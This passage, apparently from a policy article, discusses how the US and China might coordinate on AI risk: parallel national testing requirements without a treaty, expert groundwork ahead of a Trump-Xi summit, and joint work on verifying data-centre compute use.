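Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggests an approach that needs even less agreement. He thinks the realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. If both then required their developers to test for the same dangers, they would have parallel limits without a treaty. Either country could abandon its rules at any time. The approach would therefore suit limits that each would want even if the other didn't keep them, such as stopping a model from helping terrorists, but not a ceiling on capabilities, which would put a country at a disadvantage if its rival ignored it.

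The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) appeared ten days before the Washington summit, when fear of catastrophic risks had pushed AI to the top of the agenda. Its full title adds that readers should not count the two leaders out either. That is sensible, since both have changed their positions within weeks, but it is hard to plan around a change of mind. Technical experts can at least have an agreement ready to sign if the leaders do change their minds. Liao made a similar point about military AI, where he thinks there are too few concrete scenarios for how errors could start or escalate a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said.

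For AI capabilities, the equivalent preparation would be to work out which limits each country could check on its own and which would need inspectors. For example, American and Chinese specialists could test ways to confirm how much computing power a data centre had used without revealing what it had trained. They could truthfully justify the work now as a way to investigate incidents, without committing either government to a limit. If a near miss later frightened both leaders, they could choose from limits that their own experts had already tried to evade.
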